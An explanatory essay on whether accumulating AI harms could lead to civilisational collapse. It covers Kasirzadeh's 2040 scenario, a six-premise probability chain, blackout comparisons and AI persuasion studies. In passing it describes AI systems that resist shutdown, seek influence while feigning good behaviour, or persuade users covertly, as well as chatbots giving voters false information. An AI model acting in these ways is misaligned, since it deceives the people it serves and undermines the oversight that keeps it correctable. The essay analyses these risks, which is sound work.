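# Can the harms AI does today build up into a catastrophe?

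## What the claim is and where it comes from

The accumulative hypothesis about artificial intelligence holds that many smaller disruptions from AI systems can weaken a society until some shock, perhaps one it would once have survived, sets off a collapse it cannot recover from. It competes with the more familiar view that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, takes over or destroys humanity all at once. The accumulative hypothesis starts with ordinary harms that AI does now. For example, *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) mentions in passing that people who let an AI plan a hiking trip ended up stranded on a notoriously dangerous mountain.

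For small harms to add up to a catastrophe, they would have to damage the things a society uses to correct its mistakes, such as reliable information, practical skill and competent institutions. Ten thousand bad hiking plans would not endanger civilisation so long as rescuers turn out, the maps stay accurate and enough people can still read them. The damage would also have to build up faster than people repair it. Something would then have to cause the weakened society to collapse, and the survivors would have to be unable to recover. Each of these is a separate claim, and a person can accept the early ones while doubting the last.

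### The terms

"Catastrophe" covers two very different outcomes. A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide, but humanity can recover from it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) roughly sets the scale at several million deaths, or severe disruption to the world's social and political order. The Covid-19 pandemic meets that standard. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The field still uses the form of this distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) compares the two outcomes to a person having their car stolen, which they can get over, and dying in a car crash.

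In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord described two ways humanity could lose everything without going extinct. One is a world in ruins, where civilisation has collapsed and can never re-establish itself. The other is a world in chains, where a totalitarian regime has locked itself in for good. The distinction from extinction matters because the accumulative hypothesis is usually about ruin and hardly ever about everyone dying.

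The remaining terms come from the study of systems, and a household budget illustrates most of them. *Resilience* is how large a shock a system can absorb and still return to its former state. A family with six months' wages in the bank can recover from a lost job within the year. A *balancing feedback* counteracts a change. When the family sees its savings falling, it stops eating out, and the savings recover. A *reinforcing feedback* enlarges a change. An unpaid credit card bill accrues interest, which makes the bill larger and harder to pay.

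A *threshold* is a level of stress beyond which a system shifts abruptly to a different state. A family's rent arrears, for example, can grow for months with little visible effect until they reach the point at which the landlord may evict, and the family loses its home. The *trigger* is the shock that sets off the collapse of an already weakened system. If the family's car breaks down, a repair bill that would have been a nuisance two years earlier now uses up the rent money. Someone who looked only at the final month would blame the car and overlook how the family's finances had weakened before it broke down.

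*Systemic risk* is the risk that the failure of one part of a connected system brings down much of the rest. When one power station fails, its load shifts to others, which may then overload and fail too. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain, where a minor disruption can set off a disproportionately large collapse.

### One decisive event, or many smaller ones

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew the contrast that gave the hypothesis its name. On the *decisive hypothesis*, an AI catastrophe would come as one abrupt, large event. The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computing power to make more paperclips, uses that power to find better ways of acquiring more computing power, and stops anyone who tries to switch it off. Kasirzadeh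 argues that this story ends in catastrophe because all its feedback loops are reinforcing. Nothing limits the machine in the way that a shortage of prey limits the number of predators, and no important part of the world economy is beyond its reach.

In the accumulative story, many AI systems, none of them especially powerful, each disturb a different part of society. Recommendation systems disturb politics, trading programs disturb markets, and cheap hacking tools disturb infrastructure. These disturbances spread through the connections between the parts and make one another worse. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but in her account society's capacity to correct itself declines over time, so each new disruption becomes more likely to add to existing trouble than to prompt a repair. Eventually "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She illustrates the process with an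 imagined world of 2040 and leaves locating the critical threshold to other work. Her hypothesis describes a mechanism without assigning it a probability.

The two hypotheses differ in the technology they require. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). That kind of forecast depends on systems that people can no longer control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the AI systems of the time could not bring this about, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), though the same article points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The accumulative hypothesis does not depend on whether uncontrollable systems are built. It requires more use of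 the kinds of AI that already exist, and a failure to repair the harm they do.

The two hypotheses also call for different remedies. Kasirzadeh pairs the decisive hypothesis with centralised control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk among banks.

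The contrast reflects a dispute between two groups of researchers. Manipulation, disinformation, surveillance and job loss are usually classed as AI ethics, which people who worry about extinction have tended to treat as a separate and less important subject. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". If harms accumulate in the way Kasirzadeh describes, it is a mistake to separate the two subjects, because the ethicists are studying the early stages of an existential risk. This conclusion is attractive to anyone who wants the two groups to get along, but that is not evidence that it is true.

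Kasirzadeh cites Ord for the opposing view. In a passage she quotes, he treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes any combination of events that is merely bad in total. He adds that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh reads this as an endorsement of the decisive hypothesis, though it would not be quite fair to Ord to stop there.

 

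Ord's sentence is about what counts as the catastrophe, and it leaves open how long the causes took. Kasirzadeh notes that Ord elsewhere calls climate change "a gradual, continuous process". An accumulative collapse also has a moment after which recovery is impossible, and Ord could call that moment the decisive event without changing his position.

The remaining dispute is about whether the final shock would have caused the catastrophe without the years of erosion before it. In the paperclip story it would have, but in the accumulative story society would have been harmed for a time and survived.

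### How the idea developed

The idea that humanity might lose its future slowly is older than any AI system now in use. Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four kinds: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bangs are relatively sudden disasters that end in extinction, and they include "badly programmed superintelligence". Whimpers are gradual, like the catastrophe in the accumulative hypothesis, but the resemblance is slight because they happen to a posthuman civilisation, one that has already gone far beyond present human abilities. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition that erodes such a civilisation's core values over a very long time.

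His crunches, in which human life goes on but humanity never gets to develop further, are a closer match. In one of Bostrom's examples, gradual erosion is followed by a shock. An advanced society uses up its easily available resources, a separate cataclysm then destroys its technology, and the survivors lack the coal, oil and minerals to rebuild. However, Bostrom thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, and advised against letting the possibility of one dominate people's thinking. That ranking may help explain why so much later work concentrated on sudden events.

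The legal scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, objected to that focus. They accepted Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid but argued that researchers had explored too few of the routes to them. They borrowed a distinction from disaster studies between a hazard (the external source of danger), vulnerability (the weakness in the system) and exposure (the contact between the two). An earthquake is a hazard, but it puts people at risk only if their buildings can collapse (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). This implies that a minor hazard might destroy a fragile society, even if a robust one could survive something much larger.

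Liu and colleagues also applied the scheme to AI, six years before Kasirzadeh. They wrote that unemployment through automation, widespread cyberattacks and computational propaganda do not lead directly to catastrophe, but that such trends could damage international cooperation so badly that humanity loses the ability to deal with other dangers, such as climate change and synthetic biology. Researchers can use this classification and its examples to decide where to look for weakness, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how much weakness AI has added.

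A year later, a version of the claim came from within AI safety research. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a two-part story in place of the image of a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise. In the first part, AI makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Police forces drive down reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime, and companies drive up profit, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Human reasoning gradually loses its power to steer society, and people may never reach a moment when they agree that things have gone wrong. Ord's definition does become hard to apply here, because it requires a decisive moment and this part of the story may not contain one that anybody could identify.

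The second part of *What failure looks like* ends in a sudden collapse. Some AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and they behave well as long as it is to their advantage. Society comes to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures from which humans cannot recover. This scenario combined a weakened society with a trigger five years before Kasirzadeh's paper, but it also includes AI systems with goals of their own, which the accumulative hypothesis does not need. One reader objected under the post that its phrasing hid the force involved, because once armies are automated, AI systems with the wrong goals can dispossess humanity by military means, however gradual the decline that led there. The objection is a good one, since a decline that starts slowly can still end in a takeover.

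Kasirzadeh's 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies* turned these strands into an explicit hypothesis about AI that starts from present-day social harms. The hypothesis drew wider attention in 2026, mostly under a different name. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* covered "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state. Landymore's article took up the CBS story the next day and quoted Jay Chooi, the head of a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, who ranks this danger first.

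The same month, Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, offered a reason to expect the slow version in particular. AI agents are currently far more capable than they are reliable, and he thinks this gap protects people against a sudden takeover. But most ways of closing the gap involve rebuilding human work around what AI can do, and that rebuilding worries him. His argument gives some reason to expect growing dependence on AI, but getting from dependence to catastrophe takes further steps.

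### Three claims that often run together

Landymore moves within a few paragraphs from a future in which humans are empty vessels for a machine's decisions to stranded hikers, and then to students who let AI do their thinking. These may be stages of one process or quite different things. Writers on slow catastrophe often conflate three claims that need different evidence.

The boldest version of the claim is that erosion can cause collapse without an outside shock, because the damage compounds until institutions stop working. Liu and colleagues cite historical research, including Jared Diamond's, in which civilisations can collapse slowly. Making the same case for AI would require showing that reinforcing feedback loops outpace every balancing one. Evidence that things are getting worse would not be enough, since many problems get worse for a while and then prompt people to fix them.

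A more modest claim is that erosion leaves society exposed to a shock from elsewhere, such as a pandemic or a war that has nothing to do with AI. On this view AI is what researchers call a risk factor, a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely or worse. Supporting this claim requires showing how much resilience AI has removed. Kasirzadeh's definition is closest to this claim because it requires a trigger, although the trigger in her own scenario is an AI-driven cyberattack. Her comparison with a frog in slowly heating water fits the definition badly, because the frog dies of the heat without any trigger, which illustrates collapse from erosion alone.

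Another claim is that humans could permanently lose their influence without any collapse. Essential services would keep running and the economy may well grow. In Christiano's first story, people do get richer for a while. Jan Kulveit, who helped coin the term "gradual disempowerment", argues in a passage Landymore quotes that it doesn't require AI systems to seize power deliberately. Such a future could still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity's potential would be permanently lost. Yet a society in that condition might be resilient enough to absorb every shock. Proof that AI had made institutions sturdier would therefore count heavily against the other two claims but would not help refute this one.

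## The argument in six premises

Kasirzadeh argues for the accumulative hypothesis largely through one imagined history, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for the harms it describes: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Telling events in order can make the whole chain seem likely, so it helps to split the story into its six separate claims.

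### The perfect storm

The year is 2040. AI assistants make decisions for people and keep them company. AI agents run much of industry and the home, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over a network.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that reasoned debate is almost impossible. Each successful manipulation makes people easier to manipulate. Criminals hijack networks of household devices and use them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted the mass surveillance once associated with authoritarian states, and people censor themselves because they might be watched.

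Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared, because AI systems handle their own maintenance. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split between an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and automated trading makes the markets volatile.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity and essential services. The markets, already unstable, crash, and the losses lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have left people divided, which hinders every attempt to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, which used to make minor errors, begin to fail seriously. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

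Some of the harms contribute little to this sequence. The pathogens never reappear, and it is hard to say what surveillance contributes once the power fails. The story also stops before the irreversible collapse that the hypothesis requires. In its last lines, recovery is extremely difficult and irreversible collapse is still only a real possibility.

### Four stages of failure

The story rests on a general account of how connected systems fail, which Kasirzadeh takes from systems analysis and divides into four stages. A *perturbation* is the initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. In *propagation*, the disturbance spreads along the connections between parts, as when one trading error sets off a string of automated responses. In *amplification*, it grows as it spreads, either because later systems build on the faulty output of earlier ones or because the effects return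 to their source. In a *transition*, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, as glass shatters under increasing pressure.

Suppose a widely used AI model overvalues houses. Banks that rely on it lend too much. The extra lending pushes up prices, and the higher prices go into the model's next valuations, which rise again. Eventually some borrowers default, lenders panic, and prices fall much faster than they rose.

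The four stages happen twice in the MISTER scenario, at very different speeds. Over about fifteen years, many small perturbations spread and worsen one another until society is fragile. After the cyberattack, a single large perturbation goes through the same stages in perhaps a few weeks. Kasirzadeh does not separate the two runs, but they need different evidence. A study of how blackouts spread provides a good deal of evidence about the fast run and almost none about the slow one. The slow run also distinguishes her hypothesis from a superintelligence's takeover, which she likewise describes as a perturbation that spreads and amplifies.

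### The premises

Kasirzadeh does not number her premises, but the argument needs at least these:

1. AI that exists now damages functions that society depends on.
2. The damage builds up faster than people repair it.
3. Harms in different domains make one another worse.
4. Society's resilience therefore falls towards a threshold.
5. A shock then cascades through the weakened society.
6. The resulting collapse cannot be undone.

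Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not automatically support the whole pathway. The warning applies especially to this argument, because evidence for the first premise is by far the easiest to collect.

Even that premise needs support from a measured loss of function, such as voters becoming worse at telling true reports from false ones, or doctors diagnosing less accurately when their AI tool is switched off. A list of incidents is not enough. Counting deepfakes, for instance, doesn't establish whether they have affected voters' judgement. If deepfakes multiplied and voters' judgement held steady, that would count against the premise.

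Figures on damage alone cannot show whether damage outpaces repair, because that depends on the rates of both. The premise is more likely to be true if the same failures keep returning on a larger scale after institutions have tried to fix them, and less likely if harms surge and then decline as laws and habits adapt.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh has in effect assumed the answer, because all the feedback in her scenario is reinforcing and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is nearly right, except that in her discussion of politics, citizens do resist surveillance. Governments respond with more of it, so even the resistance makes things worse. Jedlička is right that the scenario leaves out an important force, since real opposition sometimes wins, but does not show that this force is strong enough to stop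 the decline.

For harms to worsen one another, a change in one domain has to produce a measurable change in another. If towns that lost jobs to automation later became more receptive to disinformation than otherwise similar towns, that would be evidence of such an effect. But one harm can also reduce another. Losing all trust in what they see online harms people, though it may also make them harder to manipulate with a fake video.

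Lost resilience is hard to observe because a system can work normally while its safety margin disappears. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, discussing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, takes financial crises as the model case. Banks ran down their cash reserves over decades, but a bank that came up short could borrow from another, so these shortfalls did not prompt stricter rules. The system looked robust until reserves fell below a tipping point. Central banks now run stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh thinks researchers need similar measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. A cruder test is whether recovery from shocks of similar size takes longer than it used to. Shorter recovery times would undermine the premise.

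The evidence that the threshold exists is even weaker. Kasirzadeh herself says that researchers have yet to build models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data and experiments.

In a cascade, local failures would spread further than they once did. Working backups would be evidence against a cascade, but only if they are really separate, so checking what they depend on is more informative than counting them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards that look independent can fail together when they rely on the same communications or power supply.

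Even after a collapse, it would be hard to tell whether it was permanent, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years might recover after eighty. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would prevent every realistic way of recovering. Some past societies rebuilt after collapsing, which is evidence against this premise, though Kasirzadeh replies that none of them was as interconnected as the modern world.

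### Multiplying the steps

If the argument needs all six premises, the probability that it is right is the product of six conditional probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. So p₄ is the chance that resilience is falling, given that AI does damage, the damage outpaces repair, and the harms worsen one another. That may be much higher than the unconditional chance that resilience is falling. Multiplying these conditional probabilities does not require the premises to be independent.

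The first five premises describe a global catastrophe, and the last makes it an existential one. With the same invented figure at every step, the results are:

| Probability of each step | First five premises | All six premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Someone who gives each step a 70% chance should therefore give the conclusion about a 12% chance. Raising every step to 90% more than quadruples that. A single unlikely step can also lower the result sharply. Five steps at 90% and one at 10% give about 6%, half the result when every step is at 70%.

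These figures are easy to misuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the typical mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Once Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

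Yudkowsky mainly faults people for not properly conditioning each step's probability on the earlier steps having happened. If Trump survives four stages that each looked like a coin toss, the forecaster has probably misjudged the race and should raise Trump's odds for the remaining stages. Likewise, if damage has outpaced repair for years and harms make one another worse, resilience has almost certainly fallen, so 0.7 is too low for that premise.

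He also observes that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so anyone can lower a conclusion's probability by splitting the argument into more premises. If they assign 0.7 to each premise, the conclusion's probability is 0.34 with three premises and 0.01 with twelve.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his figures were already conditional, and that he wanted to see how well the method performs in practice before anyone called it a fallacy. That seems fair. The Silver example shows that a person can do the multiplication badly, which is a reason to do it carefully.

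Another problem is that the chain covers only one route. Society might collapse from erosion alone, or humans might permanently lose their influence without any collapse. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) deals with a similar problem for AI takeover by adding the probabilities of two separate paths to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the general version:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without that catastrophe)

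If every step has a probability of 0.7, the first term is 0.17 × 0.7, or about 0.12. If the other routes had a combined 5% chance, the total would be about 0.17.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that adding routes can also mislead, because slightly generous figures for many routes add up to a large overestimate. If ten mutually exclusive routes are each given 5% when the right figure is 1%, the total comes to 50% instead of 10%.

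It is also unclear what a figure like 0.7 means for some of the premises. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and the 2% reflected the astronomers' uncertainty, which further measurements resolved. The premise about irreversibility may be similar. If modern societies can always rebuild, the probability of existential catastrophe by this route is zero, however badly everything else goes.

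Kasirzadeh sees "no inherent reason" to think her accumulative hypothesis is less likely than the decisive one. The arithmetic is consistent with her view, because the decisive hypothesis also depends on a chain of steps. But the lack of a reason to rank one lower is not evidence that they are equally likely, and nobody has measured how likely the steps in either chain are.

### Whether the scenario is really accumulative

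In her introduction, Kasirzadeh writes that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could set off the cascade. But a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is a large perturbation, and it might devastate even a healthy society. In that case, the fifteen years of erosion would have contributed little to the catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a related objection. They share Kasirzadeh's interest in slow, systemic harms, but say that her account "still relies on threat actors such as cyberattackers". They worry instead about people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests on the current path of capitalism. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

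The objection is right about much of the scenario. Removing malicious actors also removes the hijacked devices, the engineered pathogens, most of the disinformation and the final attack. Job losses, concentrated wealth, unstable markets and government surveillance remain. This is still a troubled world, but Kasirzadeh does not explain how it would collapse.

Attackers are a realistic concern. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported a wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in August. Two months later, Sabin's *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (2026) described new research on AI's growing skill at such attacks. But these reports support the accumulative hypothesis less than they seem to, because the more damage an attacker can do unaided, the less a catastrophe depends on society having been weakened first.

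The best reply on Kasirzadeh's behalf is that a healthy society would have survived the same attack. Its markets would have been steadier, its citizens would have believed emergency instructions, and its governments would have helped one another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, make the general point with the example of an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

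This reply makes the scenario accumulative only if it is true. Kasirzadeh describes what the attack does to the damaged world of 2040, but not what it would have done to an undamaged one. She also doesn't say whether the damaged world would have collapsed without any attack.

The scenario would illustrate her hypothesis better with a smaller trigger, which need not involve an enemy. On 28 April 2025 the power failed across Spain, Portugal and a small part of France. The president of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed "a perfect storm of multiple factors" and said there was no single cause (Euronews, 2026). ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that local developments can affect a whole system. In November 2026 a run of outages in the United States hit Microsoft, banks and air traffic. Skinner (2026), in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, reported that officials had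 found no evidence of coordination or malice and had attributed the halt to flights to problems during an upgrade of ageing equipment.

Society absorbed these shocks. In Spain and Portugal, power was back everywhere within about 16 hours, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. That fits the claim that reasonably healthy societies survive large blackouts. It is weak evidence about the MISTER attack, though, because Spain and Portugal had a working continent next door, which three blacked-out continents would lack.

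Two blackouts in New York come closer to the missing comparison, because similar shocks hit the same city in different conditions. The 1965 blackout affected 25 million people across the region, and New Yorkers handled it so calmly that it became a symbol of the city's resilience. The 1977 blackout affected only 9 million, but by then the city was in economic decline and crime was rising. In the 25 hours before the power returned, arsonists set more than 1,000 fires and looters ransacked 1,600 shops, as TIME's *Why the 1977 Blackout Was One of New York's Darkest Hours* recounts.

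The two blackouts were twelve years apart and differed in many ways, including the sweltering weather in 1977, which may have contributed to the looting. *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City* (Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues, 1987) compared neighbourhoods during the 1977 blackout, when all of them had the same weather. Looting was heavier where unemployment, violent crime and distrust of the police were higher, and lighter where neighbours were more cohesive. These are correlations, and long-standing poverty in some districts could explain both the distrust and the looting. Even so, we would expect this pattern if the harm from a shock depends on the condition of the society it hits.

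New York is also evidence against the last premise. In 1977 it was a weakened society that took a shock badly, but it recovered. When another blackout hit eight states and part of Canada in August 2003, there were no reports of mass looting, according to the History News Network.

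## False content, persuasion and public trust

The first premise is that AI already damages functions society depends on. Shared information is a good place to test this because researchers have run many experiments in that area. They fear *epistemic degradation*, a decline in a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge. This is too broad to measure directly, but researchers can try to measure four parts of it: how much false content circulates, how far AI shifts beliefs, how accurate AI's own answers are, and whether people still trust reliable sources.

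False content, persuasion and public trust can change independently. Chatbots might become more accurate while trust in newspapers falls. One fake video that fools a newsroom would do more damage than a million that hardly anyone watches.

### False content and its audience

AI has made false text, images and video very cheap to produce. In 2023 Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, argued with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier that fears about AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon takes a similar view of elections, because political opinions are hard to shift, people are already sceptical of political messages, and every message competes for scarce attention. He also thinks AI gives producers of misinformation only a limited edge. On this view, someone who could already write a hundred false posts gains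 little by writing a million if the same few people read them.

AI now writes a growing share of social media posts, but that share doesn't measure how many people are misled, because the posts may be true or may go unread.

A case from the 2026 US midterm elections shows how a small amount of false content can reach a large audience. In June a firm called Wedgewood Polls began publishing surveys of American races, and The New York Times and other poll aggregators picked up its numbers. On 20 October the firm admitted that it had no real data behind most of the surveys. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that by then the firm had appeared in AI platforms' answers about 15 races.

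Human experts accepted the false numbers before chatbots spread them further, and human experts also exposed the fraud. FiftyPlusOne, one of the aggregators that had used the polls, investigated raw data it received from Wedgewood on 15 October, and Wedgewood confessed five days later.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence that AI can change people's minds is much stronger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular side, and rated it again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

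Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. One month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

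The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were broadly accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may therefore be a by-product of producing so many claims, rather than the reason the model persuades people. This is only partly reassuring, since the false claims could still leave people with false beliefs.

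Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments during real election campaigns (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the conversations lasted only three to five rounds but shifted candidate preferences several times as much as typical political advertisements do. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

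Here too the models made many factual claims, some of them false. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A campaign could therefore mislead voters unintentionally, using a chatbot it had told to stick to the facts.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

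The AI's advantage seems to have been speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did just as well. The advantage exists in text and may not carry over to a conversation on a doorstep.

The same persuasive ability can also correct false beliefs. In nine trials, conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). In a 2026 experiment, a single conversation about economic policy shifted people's views by 0.36 standard deviations. These experiments show that AI can shift beliefs, but its effect on shared knowledge depends on who uses it and for what.

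Simon's position has only partly held up. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he admits that five years earlier he would have doubted that chatbots could beat experienced campaigners at getting people to give money. He still thinks that getting someone's attention is the hard part, and the evidence mostly supports this.

### From the laboratory to real campaigns

Researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which a campaign usually cannot do. The effect on an electorate depends on how many voters have such a conversation and how much of the effect lasts until they vote. Suppose a campaign persuades one voter in ten to talk to its chatbot a month before an election. If each conversation shifts views by 9.4 points and 40% of that shift remains when people vote, the average shift across all voters is 0.1 × 9.4 × 0.4, or about 0.4 points on a 100-point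 scale, before counting any effect from an opposing campaign's chatbot.

Reaching people also costs money. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

A company that wanted to influence people's views could reach the millions of users it already has. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The claims were too blatant to go unnoticed. A subtler version might be more dangerous. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

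Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as a single open conversation (0.36). When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a ballot proposal, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion shifted it by about 1, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

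One reason was that 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the message. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a subject that comes up easily in talk about work and money, and had added features partway through to prompt more conversations about economics. But even the people who did encounter the message changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark is a weaker argument than a long discussion.

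This experiment matters more to the accumulative hypothesis than the larger ones because it tested repeated exposure. If small nudges added up, the effect should have grown over time, but weekly surveys showed no such growth. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

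Fading may also limit how far persuasion can build up. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each moves them 10 points, and 40% of their total shift survives from one month to the next. The total levels off near 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. But if the part that survives the first month is permanent, each conversation adds 4 lasting points and the shift keeps growing. A single follow-up after about a month, like those in the *Science* and *Nature* studies, cannot distinguish between these patterns.

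Velez and colleagues may have underestimated what a determined company could do. Their chatbot was deliberately restrained, and they changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. But people in the covert group rated even this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade people would risk losing customers, at least while they had alternatives.

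Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli concluded that there was no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see it working. His argument is reasonable for large effects but weak for small ones, since an effect of one percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result, even though it could decide a close race.

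### What chatbots told voters

Most American adults had not consulted AI about the midterms and did not plan to. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the polling partnership AP-NORC. About 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for.

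Those who did ask could get wrong or outdated answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI platforms conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the platforms' answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. NPR reported the result the day before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

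By Gardner's figures, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told NPR that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got similar results on the web.

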